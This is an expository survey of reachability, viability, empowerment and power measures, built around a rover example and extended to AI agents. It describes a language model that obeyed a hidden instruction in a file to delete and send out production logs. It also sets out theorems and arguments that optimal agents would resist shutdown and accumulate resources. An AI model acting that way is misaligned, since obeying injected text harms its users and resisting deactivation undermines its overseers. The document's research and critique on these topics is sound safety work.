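Both calculations assume that the rover sees the result of each action before it chooses the next one. With aₜ for the action at step t and dₜ for the disturbance that follows, the guarantee has the form

∃a₀ ∀d₀ ∃a₁ ∀d₁ …,

that is, there is a first action such that, whatever happens, there is a second action such that, whatever happens, and so on. A rover that has to fix its whole plan before leaving needs something stronger:

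∃a₀ ∃a₁ … ∀d₀ ∀d₁ ….

Suppose the wheels can slip at most once on the sandy ground at position 1. A rover at (1,2) can then get home by moving in until it arrives, but no fixed plan is certain to get it there. The plan "in" fails if the wheels slip, and the plan "in, in" includes an inadmissible action if they don't.

A rover that could see each disturbance before acting would do better still. In the cold, it could wait at (1,2) whenever it saw that waiting would use only one unit, and then go home. A claim that an agent "can avoid" something is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the agent will have observed before each choice, which the transition table does not include.

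### Several agents

Unlike a disturbance, another agent has aims and may help. Suppose an operator at the dock decides at every step whether the charger is on. If it is off, "charge" does nothing. The next state then depends on simultaneous choices by the agent and the operator.

A *concurrent game structure* describes such situations. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) defines it so that each agent has at least one move available in every state, and a transition function gives the next state for each combination of moves. A stranded rover therefore needs a loop. A *strategy* specifies which move one agent makes after any sequence of states. The following results show what a group can guarantee if its members coordinate their strategies, for a rover that starts from (0,3) in normal weather.

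| Outcome | Rover alone | Operator alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| the rover is never stranded | yes | no | yes |
| the rover makes a round trip | yes | no | yes |
| the round trips continue for ever | no | no | yes |
| the round trips stop eventually | yes | yes | yes |

The rover has enough charge for one trip, so it needs the operator only for later trips. In the single-agent table charging always works, which means assuming that the operator cooperates.

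In alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ means that the members of group A have strategies that make ψ true whatever the other agents do. *Alternating-time temporal logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) introduced ATL as a generalisation of older logics that could express only what holds on all paths or on some path. If A is empty, the formula means that ψ holds on all paths, and if A contains every agent, it means that ψ holds on some path. *The temporal logic of coalitional goal assignments in concurrent multi-player games* (2020) describes ATL as an extension of Marc Pauly's coalition logic, which covers what a group can guarantee in a single step.

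The kernel algorithm also finds the states from which A can keep the system safe for ever. A state stays in the set if the members of A have moves there that keep the system in the set, whatever the others do.

A second operator, Aψ, means that A cannot avoid ψ. *On Alternating-Time Temporal Logic, Hyperproperties, and Strategy Sharing* (2023) explains this as every strategy for A leaving open some path on which ψ happens. This is weaker than saying that the other agents can force ψ. Suppose two rovers meet head-on in a gully, and each must simultaneously choose the north or the south side. They collide if they choose the same side. Neither rover can avoid or force a collision by itself. Together they can do either, and so can a single rover if it sees the other's choice first.

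Alur and colleagues found that the time needed to check an ATL formula grows only linearly with the size of the game structure and the length of the formula. But the size of the structure includes every combination of the agents' moves, and ten agents with four moves each have 4¹⁰ combinations, over a million, in every state. A richer version, ATL*, allows temporal operators to be combined freely, as in "the round trips continue for ever", but checking it takes doubly exponential time.

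Strategic ability also differs from causing an outcome. Kerkhove and colleagues consider a car with a distracted driver and an automatic assistant that brakes for an obstacle. The car collides only if both keep driving. The assistant's braking is a cause of the car avoiding a collision, since the car would otherwise have hit the obstacle. But the assistant has no strategy that guarantees a collision, because the driver could brake. Kerkhove and colleagues prove that a group's actions cause an outcome exactly when the group had a strategy to prevent it, provided that everyone else acts as the causal model predicts. ATL instead requires a strategy to work whatever the others do.

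### Controllability and its limits

When the states are continuous, nobody can list them in a table. For linear systems, however, Kalman found a test that settles what is reachable in one calculation. Such a system changes at the rate

dx/dt = Ax + Bu,

where x is a list of n numbers that describe the state, u is the control, and A and B are fixed matrices. The system is *controllable* if the controls can steer it from any state to any other. Kalman's test is that the matrix

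[B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

must have rank n. The columns of B are the directions in which the controls push the state directly, and the columns of AB, A²B and so on are those in which they push it indirectly. The rank is n if these directions together cover the whole space.

For a car on a straight road, the state is its position and speed, and the control is its acceleration. The control changes the speed directly, so B = (0, 1), and the speed changes the position, so AB = (1, 0). The matrix [B AB] has rank 2, so the car is controllable.

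According to the test, the car can get from any position and speed to any other in as short a time as one likes. But the test puts no limit on u. To stop from 20 m/s within one metre, the car would have to brake at 200 m/s², about twenty times the acceleration of gravity. If it can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs

20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres.

If there is a wall 30 metres ahead, the car will hit it at 10 m/s or more, whatever the driver does. The viability kernel for "never hit the wall" contains the states in which the distance to the wall is at least v²/10, where v is the speed towards it. Like the rover at (2,1), a car outside the kernel may not have failed yet, but it can no longer avoid failing.

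Kalman's test also doesn't account for what happens on the way. On an open road, a car that can accelerate at 5 m/s² in both directions can still reach any position and speed eventually, by overshooting and coming back. The wall blocks that route. In an unstable system, limited controls can make some states unreachable even without an obstacle. For example, the system dx/dt = x + u is controllable according to the test, but if u must lie between −1 and 1, then x grows for ever from any starting point above 1, whatever the control.

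### Why the sets become hard to compute

Most nonlinear systems have no formula like v²/10, so engineers divide the state space into a grid and run the algorithms on its cells. With 100 cells along each dimension, a two-dimensional system needs 10,000 cells, a four-dimensional one needs 100 million and a six-dimensional one needs a trillion. *A Modified Riccati Transformation* put the practical limit at about four dimensions in 2013, and that limit has moved little since.

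A grid also introduces errors, because two states in the same cell can have different futures. *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) describes a standard grid algorithm that approaches the kernel from outside, so its result usually includes some states that are not viable. *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory* (2017) cites conditions under which the computed set lies inside the kernel instead. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, warn that without such conditions the computed set may neither contain the kernel nor lie inside it. The usual guarantee is only that the errors vanish as the cell size approaches zero, so an engineer can't use it to decide whether to trust a given cell on a given grid.

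Tabbara and colleagues therefore calculate two bounds for every cell. They simulate one step from the cell's centre and draw a box around the result, large enough to contain the next state from anywhere in the cell. They size the box using a known limit on how fast nearby states can move apart. Every cell the box touches counts as a possible successor. The lower bound assumes the worst successor at each step, so if the system is safe even then, the whole cell is safe. The upper bound assumes the best, so if the system fails even then, the whole cell is lost. The algorithm splits the undecided cells and repeats the calculation.

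One test of the method used a car that moves at constant speed past a round obstacle and can only steer. On a grid of 120³ cells, the method proved 56% of the cells safe and 27% lost, and left 17% undecided. When the task was to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, it classified between 88.0% and 97.7% of the state space in systems with two to four dimensions. On a model with five dimensions, it ran out of memory on an 18-gigabyte laptop after classifying only 11.5%.

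One good action is enough to prove a state safe, but proving it lost requires ruling out every action. In these experiments the car had only three steering commands. If it could steer continuously, testing those three would still prove cells safe but would no longer prove any lost, unless the boxes also covered all the commands in between.

Neural networks can approximate these sets in higher dimensions, but Tabbara and colleagues note that such approximations are generally not guaranteed to be correct. It is easier to check whether one particular trained controller is safe. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) calculate a set that contains every state the controlled system could reach, and perhaps others. If the set contains no unsafe states, the controller is safe. Otherwise, the controller may still be safe, because the system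 may be unable to reach the unsafe states in the set.

When the check fails, blocking the last action before the failure is often useless, as it would be for the rover at (2,1). Their program therefore works backwards until it finds a step where a different action would have allowed a safe continuation, and changes the controller there. It repaired unsafe controllers in three test problems. No method can succeed in every case, because exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches.

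### Safety certificates for AI agents that use tools

An AI agent that works through software tools can do things that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) calculate a limit on the probability that such an agent causes irreversible harm during a task. They look for a limit that holds for any language model driving the agent, because these models are too complicated to analyse and are soon replaced.

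The state is a short list of yes-or-no facts chosen by an engineer, such as whether the agent has permission to write files. The actions are types of tool call, plus HALT, which hands control to a human. A filter, or *shield*, lists the permitted actions D(s) in each state and blocks the rest, much like one of Ramadge and Wonham's supervisors. If the transition probabilities were known, the greatest risk of harm within k steps would be

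Vₖ(s) = max over a in D(s) of Σ p(s′ | s, a) · Vₖ₋₁(s′), summed over s′,

with V = 1 in the harmful states and V = 0 after HALT. This is the rover's formula for W with the roles reversed. The maximum now picks the most dangerous permitted action, so the result covers every model that the shield could be controlling, including a hostile one.

The probabilities have to come from logs of past tasks. For each pair of state and action, Baheri and Wei allow every set of probabilities whose total difference from the observed frequencies is at most

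β = √( (2/n) · ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ) ),

where n is the number of observations used, k the number of possible next states, R the number of pairs and δ the accepted chance that the logs mislead. With n = 4,000, k = 2, R = 96 and δ = 0.05, β is about 0.064, so each probability can be off by about 0.032. The calculation then uses the most dangerous probabilities in the allowed range. If a pair has too few observations, it allows any probabilities at all. An algorithm removes permissions one at a time until the calculated risk is within a chosen budget.

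Baheri and Wei built a shield from 12,000 logged episodes in a small grid world where the true probabilities were known. Its certified risk was 0.072, and its true worst-case risk was 0.009. They repeated the procedure on 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk was below the certified risk every time.

The second test used a simulated file system in which the agent had to get confirmation before changing a protected file. The logs came from a careful scripted agent and contained no dangerous actions. A shield that took the observed frequencies as exact assigned zero probability to unseen dangers, so it found no risk and forbade nothing, and a hostile controller caused harm every time. The robust shield treated the probabilities of these unseen dangers as unknown and blocked the actions that could lead to harm, forbidding only 4.2% of the state-action pairs.

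Baheri and Wei then tested the scripted agent and three small language models (each at two settings) with this shield, for 150 episodes apiece. In 39 of the 150, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and send them out. The rate of harm ranged from zero to 84.7% without the shield, and fell to zero across all 1,050 episodes with it. Without the shield, the largest model obeyed the hidden instruction in 31 of the 39 episodes that contained it. The shield stopped this without reducing the model's success rate of 55.3%. Another model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%, because after the shield blocked a call, the model went back to get the confirmation it had skipped.

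The guarantee depends on assumptions that the test environment met by design. HALT has to be safe in every state where harm has not occurred. This puts all those states in the viability kernel, as if the rover could be picked up from anywhere. But an agent halfway through moving a live database may have no safe way to stop.

The yes-or-no facts must also have the Markov property. When Baheri and Wei deleted the fact that recorded confirmation, their statistical test detected a violation, but they stress that such a test can only refute a choice of facts, never prove it sufficient. If the next-state probabilities vary with the earlier history by a total of η, the certified risk over T steps can rise by up to Tη/2. The largest variation they measured in the file system was 0.08, no more than chance alone would produce. If it were real, it could add up to 0.4 to the risk over ten steps, when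 the risk budget was 0.05.

### Sampled reachable sets for generative models

A reachable set can also describe what a user can get a generative model to produce. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) treat a conversation as a control system in which the user's prompts are the controls. They measure one feature of each reply, such as its formality on a scale from 0 to 1. The reachable set contains the values that some sequence of prompts can produce from a given opening.

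Nobody can search all possible prompts, so they draw prompts at random from a chosen distribution and record the results. They divide the scale into N bins and ignore any bin that a random conversation hits with probability below p. The chance that m conversations all miss a particular bin above this threshold is at most (1 − p)ᵐ, so the chance that they miss any such bin is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below δ, one needs

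m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p),

and the theorem also requires m to be at least N. With ten bins and p = δ = 0.05, 104 conversations are enough. The formula does not depend on how the model works or how large it is.

A user would also like the result not to depend on how the conversation began. Cheng and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure for many openings and keep only the values reached from every one. This estimates the set of values reachable from at least, say, 90% of openings. The chance of an error grows with each opening, so each estimate has to be much more reliable than the final result. With 57 openings and 95% confidence in each estimate, the confidence that all of them are correct would be only about 5%.

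In one experiment, three language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters were asked for stories of a given formality and told after each reply whether it was too formal or too informal. After five turns, none of the models covered the whole formality scale. When the first prompt included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it, but SmolLM3-3B still did not. Replies often overshot the target even though the feedback stated both the requested and the actual score. Larger models covered more of the scale, but a model with 14 billion parameters still missed the requested value by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scores. Image models had similar trouble. When asked for between 0 and 20 objects, the best one was off by a median of 3.5.

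In *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026) present the result for Gemma3-4B without examples as a proof of what the model cannot do. The controllable set covered barely half the scale, and they conclude that no admissible sequence of prompts could produce the rest. They suggest that regulators could use such certificates because each "holds independent of any particular prompt distribution".

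The theorem does not show that a value missing from the sampled set is unreachable. Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only for the chosen distribution of prompts, the chosen openings and the chosen measure. In their own experiment, the same model covered the whole scale once the prompt contained examples. A missing value is therefore one that this kind of prompting rarely produces. By the same method, the padlock with 100,000 combinations would count as impossible to open. The sampled set describes reasonably well what an ordinary user will see, but it gives little information about what someone could reach by searching for the one prompt that works.

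## Measuring how many options a state leaves open

We can use the reachable set and the viability kernel to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether the rover can still get home. To compare two states, we may also want to know how much the rover could still do from each. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure this, and these measures don't all rank the rover's twelve states in the same order.

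### Empowerment

*Empowerment* is the amount of influence that an agent's actions can have on later states. The definition comes from communication theory. Suppose someone sees only the state n steps later and tries to work out which actions the agent chose. The more they can work out, the more difference the actions made. The *mutual information* between the action sequence A and the later state S expresses this in bits:

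I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the actions. Both depend on how often the agent picks each action sequence. Empowerment is the highest I(A; S) that any way of picking sequences can give, which communication theorists call the *channel capacity*.

In a deterministic system, the starting state and the actions determine the final state. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) proves that empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of states the agent could be in after n steps. Two possible states give 1 bit, and eight give 3 bits. With a loop at each stranded state, the rover has the following empowerment.

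| State | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 1.58 | 2.32 | 2.58 | 3 |
| (0,3) | 1 | 2.32 | 3 | 3 |
| (2,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Over one step, the doomed rover at (2,1) has as much empowerment as the rover at the dock with a full battery, because each has two possible next states. Their empowerment first differs over two steps. In a larger model, a trap might take hundreds of steps to close, and empowerment calculated over a shorter horizon would not reveal it.

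Even with a longer horizon, empowerment counts bad outcomes as options. Three of the eight states within the rover's reach from (0,3) are stranded or doomed, and they add to its 3 bits of empowerment just as the other five do.

The definition uses the best way of picking actions because picking them evenly gives too much weight to duplicates. At (0,3), where "wait" and "charge" are duplicates, picking evenly gives 0.92 bits instead of 1. The gap can be much larger. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) considers an agent with 100 actions that all have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero. If one of those actions had a different effect, the agent's empowerment would be 1 bit, but picking evenly would give only 0.08 bits.

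Noise reduces empowerment. At (1,1) the standard rover has three possible next states and an empowerment of 1.58 bits. On sand, "in" fails one time in ten and leaves the rover stranded at position 1. Someone who finds it there can't tell whether it waited or tried to leave, so its empowerment falls to 1.43 bits.

Empowerment also depends on what the agent can perceive. *Empowerment* (2013) measures how much the agent can influence its later sensor readings, and describes the result as a combined measure of controllability and observability. If the rover could see only its position, its two-step empowerment at (0,3) would fall from 2.32 to 1.58 bits, because the five states it could reach include only three different positions.

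So far, the agent has fixed its whole action sequence in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version in which each action can depend on everything that happened before it. This version never gives a smaller result, since the agent can still follow a fixed sequence. It also measures influence on the whole trajectory, so two routes to the same final state count separately.

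### An average over goals

Turner and colleagues start from a different idea, that power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They represent a goal by a reward function R and draw R at random from some distribution. Their measure, which they call POWER, is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V*(s, γ) is the value of the best policy from s for the reward function R, and E is the average over the reward functions that might be drawn. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front turns the total into a weighted average reward per step.

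Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A stranded rover gets the same reward for ever, which is 1/2 on average. At (2,1) the rover can choose which of two stranded states to end up in, so it can get the larger of their rewards, which is 2/3 on average. The largest of n rewards is n/(n + 1) on average.

| State | POWER as γ approaches 0 | POWER as γ approaches 1 |
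|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 3/4 | at least 5/6 |
| (0,3) | 2/3 | at least 5/6 |
| (2,1) | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| (1,0) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

When γ is close to 0, only the next state matters, and POWER ranks the states exactly as one-step empowerment does. When γ is close to 1, POWER depends on where the rover can spend its time in the long run. From (0,3) it can settle in (0,3), (0,1), (0,0) or either stranded state. The best of these five is worth 5/6 on average, and for some reward functions cycling between states is worth more.

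The two measures therefore differ in how they treat states the rover can only pass through. Over three or more steps, empowerment gives (2,1) the same weight as (0,3), although the rover can stay at (0,3) and must leave (2,1) at once. For a patient agent, POWER counts a state only as part of something the agent can keep doing.

Oddly, both measures score a rover at the dock higher with two units of charge than with a full battery. With two units, it can settle in six states instead of five, so its POWER is at least 6/7 as γ approaches 1, and its long-run empowerment is 3.17 bits instead of 3. The scores differ because a rover with a full battery can never reach (0,2). An engineer would hardly consider this a loss, but both measures treat every state as potentially valuable.

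Unlike empowerment, which needs no assumption about goals, POWER depends heavily on the distribution of rewards. If the only rewarded state is (1,0), a rover stranded there has a POWER of 1, the highest possible. At γ = 0.9, a rover at (0,3) has a POWER of 0.81, because it needs three steps to reach that state. Turner and colleagues therefore look for comparisons that hold for most reward functions.

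### Why more reward functions favour keeping options open

Their own example has eight states. From the starting state, the agent can shut itself down for good, go left or go right, and it can never return to the start. On the left, an entrance leads to two states, A and B. The agent can stay in A, but from B it must go to A. On the right, an entrance leads to C and D, and the agent can stay in either or switch between them.

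With independent uniform rewards, POWER is 1/2 after shutdown and 2/3 at C. At A it is

(2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ),

which falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as γ rises from 0 to 1. An agent at A that prefers B can be there only every second step, and this costs a patient agent more.

The main argument starts with any reward function that makes going left strictly better than going right. If we exchange the rewards of A and C, of B and D, and of the two entrances, the agent can earn on the right everything it could previously earn on the left, so going right becomes strictly better. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right.

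Some reward functions that favour going right have no partner that favours going left. Suppose state B is worth 1, state D is worth 0.9 and every other state is worth 0. In the long run, going left earns 0.5 per step and going right earns 0.9. If the values of B and D are swapped, going left earns 0.45 and going right earns 1, so going right is better in both cases.

Turner and colleagues define "most" using the *orbit* of a reward function, which is the set of all functions that assign the same rewards to the states in any order. If eight states all have different rewards, the orbit has 8! = 40,320 members. A claim holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, it is true for at least as many members as its opposite is. This definition gives every ordering equal weight, although Turner and colleagues note that designers are more likely to specify some orderings than others.

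"Most" can also mean a plurality rather than a majority. For example, if the eight rewards are independent and uniformly distributed and the agent maximises its average reward, going right is best for 47% of reward functions, going left for 29% and shutting down for 24%.

Proposition 6.9 in their paper generalises the argument to any two actions a and a′ in a state s. It requires that the visit distributions available after a include a relabelled copy of those available after a′, where the relabelling only swaps pairs of states. Two conclusions follow, each with a further condition:

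- If the agent can't return to s after a′, then a leads to at least as much POWER for most reward distributions.
- If the agent can reach the states that lie beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those actions (or an equivalent one) in s, then a is optimal at least as often as a′.

Both conclusions hold at every discount rate. The first applies to the rover at (1,2), and "in" leads to more POWER than "out". The second doesn't apply, because waiting is another way to get home.

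Theorem 6.13's conditions are easier to meet, but it covers only agents that maximise their average reward. It compares sets of long-run behaviours, where a behaviour is the share of time the agent spends in each state. If one set contains a relabelled copy of another, and no other worthwhile behaviour shares any states with either set, then for most reward functions the larger set is at least as likely to contain an optimal behaviour.

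From (0,3), the rover can end up stranded in two ways. It can also settle in any of three dock states or repeat a trip for ever, so under most reward functions it is best to avoid getting stranded. When rewards are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, getting stranded is best in slightly under 40% of cases.

The same reasoning applies to shutdown if the model represents it as a single state with no exit. If an agent can settle in any of N states whose rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the probability that shutdown is best is at most 1/N. Turner and colleagues point to Pac-Man, where dying leads to one final screen and staying alive leaves thousands of long-run behaviours available. They conclude that agents maximising average reward would generally prevent people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that optimal policies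 for very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

They point out that the theorems cover only optimal policies in finite, fully observed environments, and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They also note that Theorem 6.13 predicts where an agent ends up, not its next action, and that in some environments seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because POWER is a mean, so a few reward functions with very high values can raise it.

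### Objections to the power-seeking theorems

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, asks whether such theorems support the fear that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity. To do so, they would have to show that agents will pursue power to a catastrophic degree, not just that power is useful to them. For example, Thorstad would find money useful for many goals but wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because other things matter too.

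Thorstad also objects to counting reorderings of rewards. For example, an agent might be able to help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most reorderings of the true moral values would favour one of the harmful acts, but nobody would infer that a moderately decent agent is likely to harm her. The likelihood of harm depends on which reward functions designers and training actually produce. Turner and colleagues grant that designers try to specify good reward functions, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Thorstad answers that this claim needs its own argument, and the theorems don't provide one. They do show that an agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody builds in a wish to avoid it.

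Another objection is that the count depends on how finely the modeller divides the states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the agent can move around in for ever but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it.

The rover example has a similar problem. If the rover has a ten-position dial that it can set only when stranded, it has twenty ways to end up stranded and still only three dock states to settle in. With independent uniform rewards, getting stranded is then best about 87% of the time.

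One could respond that a sophisticated agent wouldn't care about the dial. Thorstad finds this plausible but points out that it gives up the counting argument, because the prediction then depends on what the agent values. One could also accept the result, in which case designers could make AI systems harmless by giving them a Dreamland to enter.

A better reply is to avoid counting where possible, and Tarsney (2025) shows how in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* Tarsney's agents face a finite decision tree and care only about its final outcomes. Each position in the tree offers a set of *lotteries*, the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about from there. The agent's utility function is drawn at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function in advance and almost never makes the agent indifferent to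 everything.

A random agent is more likely to choose one position over another if the first offers every lottery the second does and more. Tarsney applies this to survival. An agent that survives could, roughly, do nothing and get the same lottery as if it had been destroyed, so surviving rules out no lottery that destruction offers. This argument doesn't compare the number of outcomes on each side, so adding a Dreamland doesn't refute it. An agent that has not yet entered Dreamland can still do so later.

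Suppose the rover at (1,2) has to choose between "in" and "out" and cares only about which state it finally settles in. After "out" it can settle in two states, and after "in" it can settle in those two or in three others. If each of the five is equally likely to be its favourite and the rover tosses a coin when both actions can lead there, it picks "in" with probability 3/5 + 1/5 = 0.8.

If the better position expands the set of lotteries in every direction, as extra money or energy might, a random agent is almost certain to choose it and would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it.

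Comparisons that rely on relabelling are weaker. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The first of these is the upper lottery with outcomes 1 and 2 exchanged, so going down offers a relabelled copy of the upper lottery and an extra one. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and one with the opposite preference goes down. A random agent is equally likely to go up or down, so the extra lottery gives going down no advantage.

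Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents choose. For example, with ten outcomes, one position might let the agent rule out any single outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, while another might let it raise one outcome's probability to 1/4 and leave the rest at 1/12 each.

| Agent | Expected utility if it rules one out | Expected utility if it boosts one |
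|---|---|---|
| values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection from the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. So which position gives more power depends on the kind of goals agents tend to have. POWER and empowerment rank every pair of states, so they must sometimes fail to predict what such agents choose.

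Tarsney concludes that the theory predicts little about agents in a world like today's, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things. It predicts more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome helps with almost any goal. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be worrying enough. This figure is an illustration, and it doesn't answer Thorstad's question about which goals training produces.

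One agent's power does not always come at the expense of another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each give way to any suggestion, so each has complete power over the toppings. Agents compete for power only when they want different things and won't give way.

### Counting only the actions that keep an agent safe

A measure of options can leave out the ways in which an agent can ruin itself. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, do this for learning programs that earn a bonus for choosing at random. The bonus at each step is proportional to the entropy of the policy, the uncertainty about which action it will pick. Adding up the entropy over time with discounting gives

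S(x, π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ · H(π(· | xₜ))],

for a policy π that starts in state x.

A safe policy can pick only *viable* actions, those that keep the system in its viability kernel. Its entropy in any state is therefore at most the logarithm of the number of viable actions there. A policy with high total entropy must keep the system in states with many viable actions, so Massiani and colleagues use total entropy to measure how many viable actions the policy keeps available in the long run. For the rover, these single-step entropy limits differ sharply from its empowerment.

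| State | One-step empowerment in bits | Viable actions | Highest safe entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,3) | 1 | wait, charge, out | 1.58 |
| (1,2) | 1.58 | wait, in | 1 |
| (1,1) | 1.58 | in | 0 |
| (2,1) | 1 | none | – |

At (1,1) the rover has three possible next states, but any mistake strands it. Unlike empowerment, this measure reflects that danger. Its weakness is that it counts duplicate labels separately, as at (0,3).

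In experiments, programs with a larger bonus kept further from danger. In a grid world with a cliff, they took a longer route to the target. Another program had to hold a pendulum upright but earned more for leaning it towards 40°, an angle at which the motor could no longer hold it. With a larger bonus, it kept the pendulum closer to vertical and coped with more random disturbance of its actions. A large bonus sometimes made a one-legged hopping robot stand still. Massiani and colleagues support the link between entropy and robustness with experiments and an informal argument, and leave a precise theory for later.

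A penalty for failing replaces the ban on unsafe actions, because the learning program doesn't know the kernel in advance. A policy that maximises reward and entropy gives every action some probability, so no finite penalty makes it perfectly safe. But a large enough penalty makes the policy's most likely action safe in every state of the kernel, and an agent that always takes that action is safe. The penalty has to grow with the entropy bonus, because a large enough bonus outweighs any fixed penalty.

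### False control and influence in the other direction

All these measures depend on the modeller having listed the actions correctly. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* includes two tests of what happens when the list is wrong. In the first, the system changes over time but has only one action. Its empowerment is 0 bits over one, two and three steps, as it should be, because a system can change without controlling anything.

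In the second test, an external schedule sets the next state and the agent's actions have no effect. The correct model gives 0 bits. If the modeller lists the schedule's two settings as actions, the model gives 1 bit even though the agent has no control. The same would happen if a timer opened and closed the rover's dock and someone entered "open" and "close" as the rover's actions. The formula can't reveal this mistake, so the modeller has to check whether the agent can change the setting.

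The paper also restricts empowerment to action sequences that use no more than the agent's starting budget. When the agent can gain more along the way, this is only an approximation. For example, a rover at (0,1) has one unit of charge and the sequence "charge, out, in" uses two, so the rule would exclude this trip even though the rover can make it by charging first.

Influence also runs from the environment to the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's *plasticity* as the amount of information that flows from its observations into its actions. Its definitions treat agent and environment symmetrically, since each turns a history into its next output. The plasticity of each therefore equals the empowerment of the other. The same holds between two people playing poker.

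Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity and empowerment over the same stretches of time can't add up to more than a limit that depends on the length of the stretches and the number of possible actions and observations. In their illustration, a mouse moves along a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. At one end, a coin toss controls the light and the lever does nothing, so the mouse can learn the most from the light there. At the other end, the lever has full control, so the mouse can influence the light the most. The rooms in between offer a mixture.

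This trade-off concerns an agent's influence under one particular policy. The rover's figures are capacities, which describe the best that any policy could do. An agent can also alternate between learning and acting.

By this definition, the standard rover has no plasticity, because its environment is deterministic and so its observations contain no new information. On sand, it can have some, because it can respond to whether its wheels gripped.

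### Penalising an agent for closing off options

Designers can also use these ideas to discourage damage that nobody thought to forbid. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give the example of a robot that breaks a vase because it stands on the shortest route. They subtract from the robot's reward a penalty that depends on how much the actual state differs from a *baseline* state. A scaling factor should make the penalty large enough that the robot walks around the vase, but small enough that it still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

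*Relative reachability* measures the difference by what the agent can no longer reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

Here s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline and the sum runs over all states x. R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x for certain and 0 if it can't get there at all. A discounted version gives lower values to states that take longer to reach.

Suppose the baseline is the state that would have resulted from waiting. At (1,2), waiting leads to (1,1), from which the rover can reach eight states, counting (1,1) itself. Going out leads to (2,1), from which the rover can reach three of those eight. The penalty for "out" is 5/12. Going in carries no penalty, since all eight states remain reachable.

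A simpler measure, *unreachability*, depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty to any irreversible step, so breaking one vase incurs the same penalty as breaking a hundred. In one test by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to push a box out of its way. It can push the box into a corner, where it stays for good, or to the side, where the agent can still move it. Neither push can be undone exactly, so unreachability penalises them equally and the agent takes the shorter route, which puts the box in the corner. Relative reachability penalises the corner more, because it puts more states out of reach.

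The choice of baseline matters just as much:

- With the *starting state* as the baseline, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that it didn't cause. In a sushi restaurant, it takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it.
- With the state that would have resulted if the agent had *never acted*, the agent may undo its own work. It earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, then puts the vase back, because without the agent the vase would have broken.
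- With the state that would have resulted from skipping only the *latest action*, the agent pays for each effect once and has no reason to undo it later.

The last baseline misses delayed effects, such as what happens after the agent places a vase on a moving belt. Krakovna and colleagues therefore also compare what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. In their grid worlds, an agent using relative reachability with this baseline avoided all three kinds of bad behaviour.

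The method assumes that doing nothing is harmless, but at (1,1) waiting strands the rover. A rover that waits there matches the baseline exactly, so it receives no penalty.

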